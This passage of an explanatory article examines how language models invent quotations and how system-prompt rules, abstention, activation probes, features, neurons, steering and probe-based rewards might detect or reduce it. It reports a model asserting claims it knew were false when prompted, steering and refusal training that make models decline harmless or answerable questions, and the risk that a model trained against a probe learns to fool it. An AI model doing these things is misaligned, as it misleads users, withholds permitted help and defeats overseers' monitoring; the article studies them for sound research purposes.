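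The rule would cover a request for a campaign leaflet with a made-up endorsement from a senator. It less clearly covers an ordinary factual answer in which Claude misremembers the senator's words, because nobody has asked for fiction or persuasion. It also mentions only public figures, which may leave out a hydrologist or an engineer.

Other parts of the November prompt are more relevant to accidental fabrication. For information Claude recalls, the prompt reads, "If not certain something it recalls is true and on-point, it says so". Claude should then suggest turning on web search. When asked about politicians, Claude should give what they "have actually said and done". Neither instruction mentions quotation marks or recommends paraphrasing when the wording is uncertain.

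No published test seems to measure whether Claude follows the rule on fictional quotations, or whether the instruction about uncertain recall makes it invent fewer quotations. The system card for Mythos 5.1 offers only indirect evidence. Safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so it does respond to such instructions. But it was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it had identified as false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. It might judge a mild invented remark in a company's marketing copy to be low-harm too.

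The scope of the rules is also uncertain. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, so the published rules may not have covered the Ars Technica reporter's tool, which was based on Claude Code. In any case, the ban on persuasive fiction doesn't cover requests like his for verbatim extracts.

### Objections to more abstention

A model that declines too often isn't much use. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. When the researcher Martin Monperrus asked various models about himself, one Qwen model replied that there was no widely recognised figure by that name. He accepts that this is true but calls the lack of any biographical information "a different kind of failure". GPT-5.1 did provide information, including two false statements.

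*KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which a model that can't answer explains where to find reliable information. Quill, for example, might name the lecture and suggest asking its organiser for the transcript. The user loses some time but can still get the real words. This helps less when the model doesn't know where the words can be found, and a model that invents quotations could presumably invent the lecture too.

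Refusing a well-documented quotation is harder to defend, and a model may do so for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the English prompt of 1 September under a Korean title, bars Claude from reproducing "passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". Read literally, this would rule out quoting a single sentence from a recent book, even if Claude had memorised it perfectly. The November prompt for Opus 5 has no such ban. A researcher who counted refusals under the September prompt could mistake compliance with this rule for caution about misquoting.

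The objection about usefulness is much weaker for obscure remarks. If the model has almost no chance of producing the exact sentence, it loses almost no correct quotations by declining to use quotation marks, and it can still paraphrase what it knows. The model therefore needs to quote famous sentences but decline to quote obscure ones. Jung and Gonen give some reason to doubt that current models do this well. Among the six open models they tested most fully, the rate of false answers about made-up things ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that declined more often when asked about made-up things also tended to decline more often when asked about real ones.

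## Trials of detectors and corrections built on a model's internal activity

A model that should quote famous sentences but decline to quote obscure ones has to tell them apart, and its internal activity may already contain some of the information it needs. Software can use this information to warn the reader, change the model's activity while it writes, or score its answers during training.

### Flagging false details as a model writes

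Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, references and other entities token by token. They asked models questions that call for long, detailed answers, such as biographies and accounts of court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or unverifiable, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. Under this rule, a genuine quotation that nobody had put online would count as a hallucination.

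A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged about 16% of unchanged entities. The planted errors included misattributed quotations, but the paper doesn't report a separate result for those.

The probe learns to predict the labels from the model's activity. For each token it calculates

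p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's vector at that token in a late layer, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, because one wrong token can make the whole entity false. A stronger version of the probe also trains some small additions to the model's weights, called adapters.

Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random false item higher than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. They sampled ten continuations, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share in group c. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

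| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training on the medical or mathematics tests, so the signal evidently carries over to new tasks. The researchers got similar results on long answers from Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. But on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so a developer trying to catch false quotations in news stories would probably need labelled stories to train on. Asking the model whether a sentence in its own long answer was a hallucination worked badly, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68.

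A probe trained on one model also worked on text from another, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal score. A publisher could therefore use a probe on an open model to check a draft written by a closed one. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model hasn't learned some of the facts that a large one gets right. A small model is even less likely to have learned a rare quotation, so its probe might flag many genuine ones.

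Semantic entropy has a weakness with quotations because it groups answers by meaning. If a model writes ten differently worded sentences that all have Dora Quill opposing building on flood plains, they form one group and score zero, the value for complete certainty, although she may have said none of them. A version for quotations would have to compare wording instead.

Probes might also need adjusting for longer passages such as quotations. The median entity in one set of labelled answers was only five tokens long. A passage's score is that of its highest-scoring token, so longer passages have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token of a true passage had an independent 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, a five-token name would cause a false alarm 2.5% of the time and a 25-token quotation about 12% of the time.

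### Features and neurons linked to false answers

A linear probe reads the whole vector and doesn't show which concepts gave an error away. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector from individual features. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activity of Gemma 2 9B into 131,072 features per layer, then looked for the layers where false answers diverge from true ones. The gap was close to zero up to layer 22 and grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. Within those layers, they ranked features by

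contribution = strength × (push towards the wrong word − push towards the correct word)

and trained a probe on the top 100.

Chen and colleagues trained the detector on 1,440 examples from HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers. On 360 further examples, its AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for HaloScope, the best of eight rival methods, and 0.63 for semantic entropy. On 4,000 trivia examples from a different collection, the detector scored 0.80, HaloScope 0.79 and semantic entropy 0.72, so most of the detector's lead over HaloScope disappeared. The researchers tested only one model, so it is uncertain whether the method works on others.

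Some features matched particular errors. One was strongly active when the model confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein, and another when it swapped Tolkien and Rowling or Jobs and Gates. Features like these might help detect misattributed quotations. The method suits fabricated quotations less well, because its ranking formula compares a wrong word with the correct one, and an invented quotation has no correct version to use in the comparison.

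Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons instead, and found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict hallucinations. These neurons also influenced over-compliance, a tendency to go along with a request when the model shouldn't. They already predicted hallucinations in the base models, so they seem to arise in pre-training.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tried silencing such neurons, without success. They repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters, and each probe selected between two and nine of 348,160 neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, detection was excellent on biomedical questions, with an AUC of 0.97, but poor on questions from web users, at 0.63. Silencing the selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activity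 didn't help either. Most of the selected neurons were also closely correlated with neurons outside the selection, and resampling the training data changed which ones the probe picked. These results suggest that the selected neurons indicate errors rather than cause them.

### How many warnings would be right

Obeso et al. and Chen et al. tested their detectors on factual answers in general, and neither group reported a separate score for quotations or a trial in a product. Even with a good score, the share of warnings that are correct would also depend on how common false quotations are.

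Suppose an editor has 1,000 quotations and 5% of them are invented. A detector catches 80% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 of the 50 invented quotations and 95 of the 950 true ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The table shows how the same detector would do on 1,000 quotations from other sources.

| Share invented | Invented and flagged | True but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
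|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

This hypothetical detector is slightly better than the best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B. That probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers consider their probes too unreliable for production use.

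If 5% of quotations are invented, the flags would still save an editor work. The editor could check 135 quotations instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 invented ones. A reader who can't check quotations gains much less, because seven in ten warnings would be wrong. That reader may soon ignore them. This problem gets worse as models improve, because a smaller share of the flags are correct when fewer quotations are invented.

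### Why a familiar name can hide false words

To tell whether a quotation is real, a detector has to read the model's activity at the quoted words as well as at the speaker's name. A model processes text in order, so if a sentence starts "Churchill once said", its activity at "Churchill" is the same whether it goes on to write a real remark or a false one.

Even there, the signal may be misleading. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question, which they measured by blocking attention to the name and seeing how far the model's predictions changed. For example, the wrong answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that training text often links with him, depends heavily on his name. But if the model has learned almost nothing about a person, it may name a city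 with little connection to the name.

In Llama 3 8B, a probe reading activity at the last token had an AUC of 0.93 when separating correct answers from errors with little connection to the name. The AUC was only 0.69 for errors that depended on the name, because the model's activity during those errors closely resembled its activity during correct recall. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the signals mainly show whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

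This matters most for famous people, because errors that depended on the name made up 29% of all errors for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, but only about 1% for those with the fewest. The experiments used short factual statements, but the findings probably apply to quotations too. If a model writes a sentence about war and credits it to Churchill, it may be using real associations with his name, so a probe could easily mistake the result for recall. A popular misquotation should be even harder to detect, because the model has actually memorised it.

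Cheang and colleagues found the same limit when they trained the model to refuse. After training on errors with little connection to the name, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to errors based on strong associations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly.

A signal about the particular fact would be more useful than one about the name. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports signals that appear before the model answers and show whether it can recall a given relationship correctly. A signal for quotations would need to show whether the model can recall the exact wording of a particular remark.

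### What steering costs

To steer a model towards declining, software adds a feature's direction d to the model's vector x as it processes the question:

new x = x + αd

Here α sets the strength. The software adds the same vector whatever the name is, which is why strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse even a question about a well-known player. The main test in *Do I Know This Entity?* counted refusals only for unknown names, so it doesn't show how many good answers the method would prevent.

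Other experiments suggest that steering can make a model much less useful. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that an earlier method of steering towards truthfulness raised the share of true answers from Llama 2 7B, but refusals rose to 31% of all answers. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true, so a steered model can score well on truthfulness while answering fewer questions. *IDEEA* proposes choosing the steering direction separately for each input, and reports that this avoids the problem.

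Steering may also affect unrelated requests. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared questions that a model can't answer with similar ones that it refuses for safety reasons. At the layer where the directions for the two kinds of refusal were closest, their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. Strengthening one direction could therefore make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests as if they were dangerous.

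There is also new reason to doubt that the unfamiliar-name feature does much in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that it increased abstention only when they pushed it beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. They also copied its value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, and calculated

share transferred = change in abstention after copying ÷ usual difference in abstention between the two questions

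Only a small fraction transferred. The same kind of test did detect an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions, so the method seems sound.

These results weaken the claim that this one feature controls whether Gemma answers, though a wider set of signals may still do so. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a broader direction for known and unknown names strongly affected abstention, but removing it had little effect. That could happen if several parts of the model carry the same information. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration, and switching off several features increased hallucination.

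Software could steer the model only when a probe detects a problem, but at that point it might as well stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tested stopping answers on SimpleQA, replacing an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. The table shows shares of all questions, calculated from their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
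| No intervention | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| Stop when the probe fires | 10% | 9% | 81% |

The method lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. GPT-5-mini's refusals on SimpleQA apparently lost about one right answer for every nine wrong ones avoided, though the two models are too different for a close comparison. Stopping the model when the probe fires is also awkward for quotations, because the model will already have written part of the false sentence. The software would have to go back to the opening quotation mark and have the model paraphrase instead.

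### Using the signals as a reward

Probes can also help to train a model to correct itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a study from the company Goodfire, did this with Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label claims in the model's long answers, and the researchers trained probes to find such claims and estimate whether they were false.
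2. When the probes flagged a claim, software asked the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the error.
4. The researchers multiplied this estimate by scores for legibility and relevance, and used the result as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Computing rewards from probe scores cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search on every answer.

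The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model's unaided writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. With the same monitoring and corrections, a model without the reinforcement learning hallucinated roughly 31% less, so a developer could get about half of the benefit without that training.

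The monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations, and about 85% of its flags were correct, though that share would fall on text with fewer errors. The model corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. The paper gives no separate results for quotations. Retraction would usually be the better response to a fabricated quotation, because the model has no real sentence to put in its place.

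Training a model against a detector could make the detector less reliable. A model rewarded according to a probe's output might learn to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects false claims. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore affect its score only through the words it wrote.

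After 360 training steps, the reward probes identified good corrections just as well from the trained model's activity as from the frozen copy's, though the researchers acknowledge that further training could change this. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so the evaluation could miss errors that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers did check some of its labels by hand.

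A frozen copy doesn't correct errors that the probe missed from the start. If the probe classifies a well-known misquotation as genuine recall, the model will never have to reconsider the line, and training won't penalize it for repeating it.
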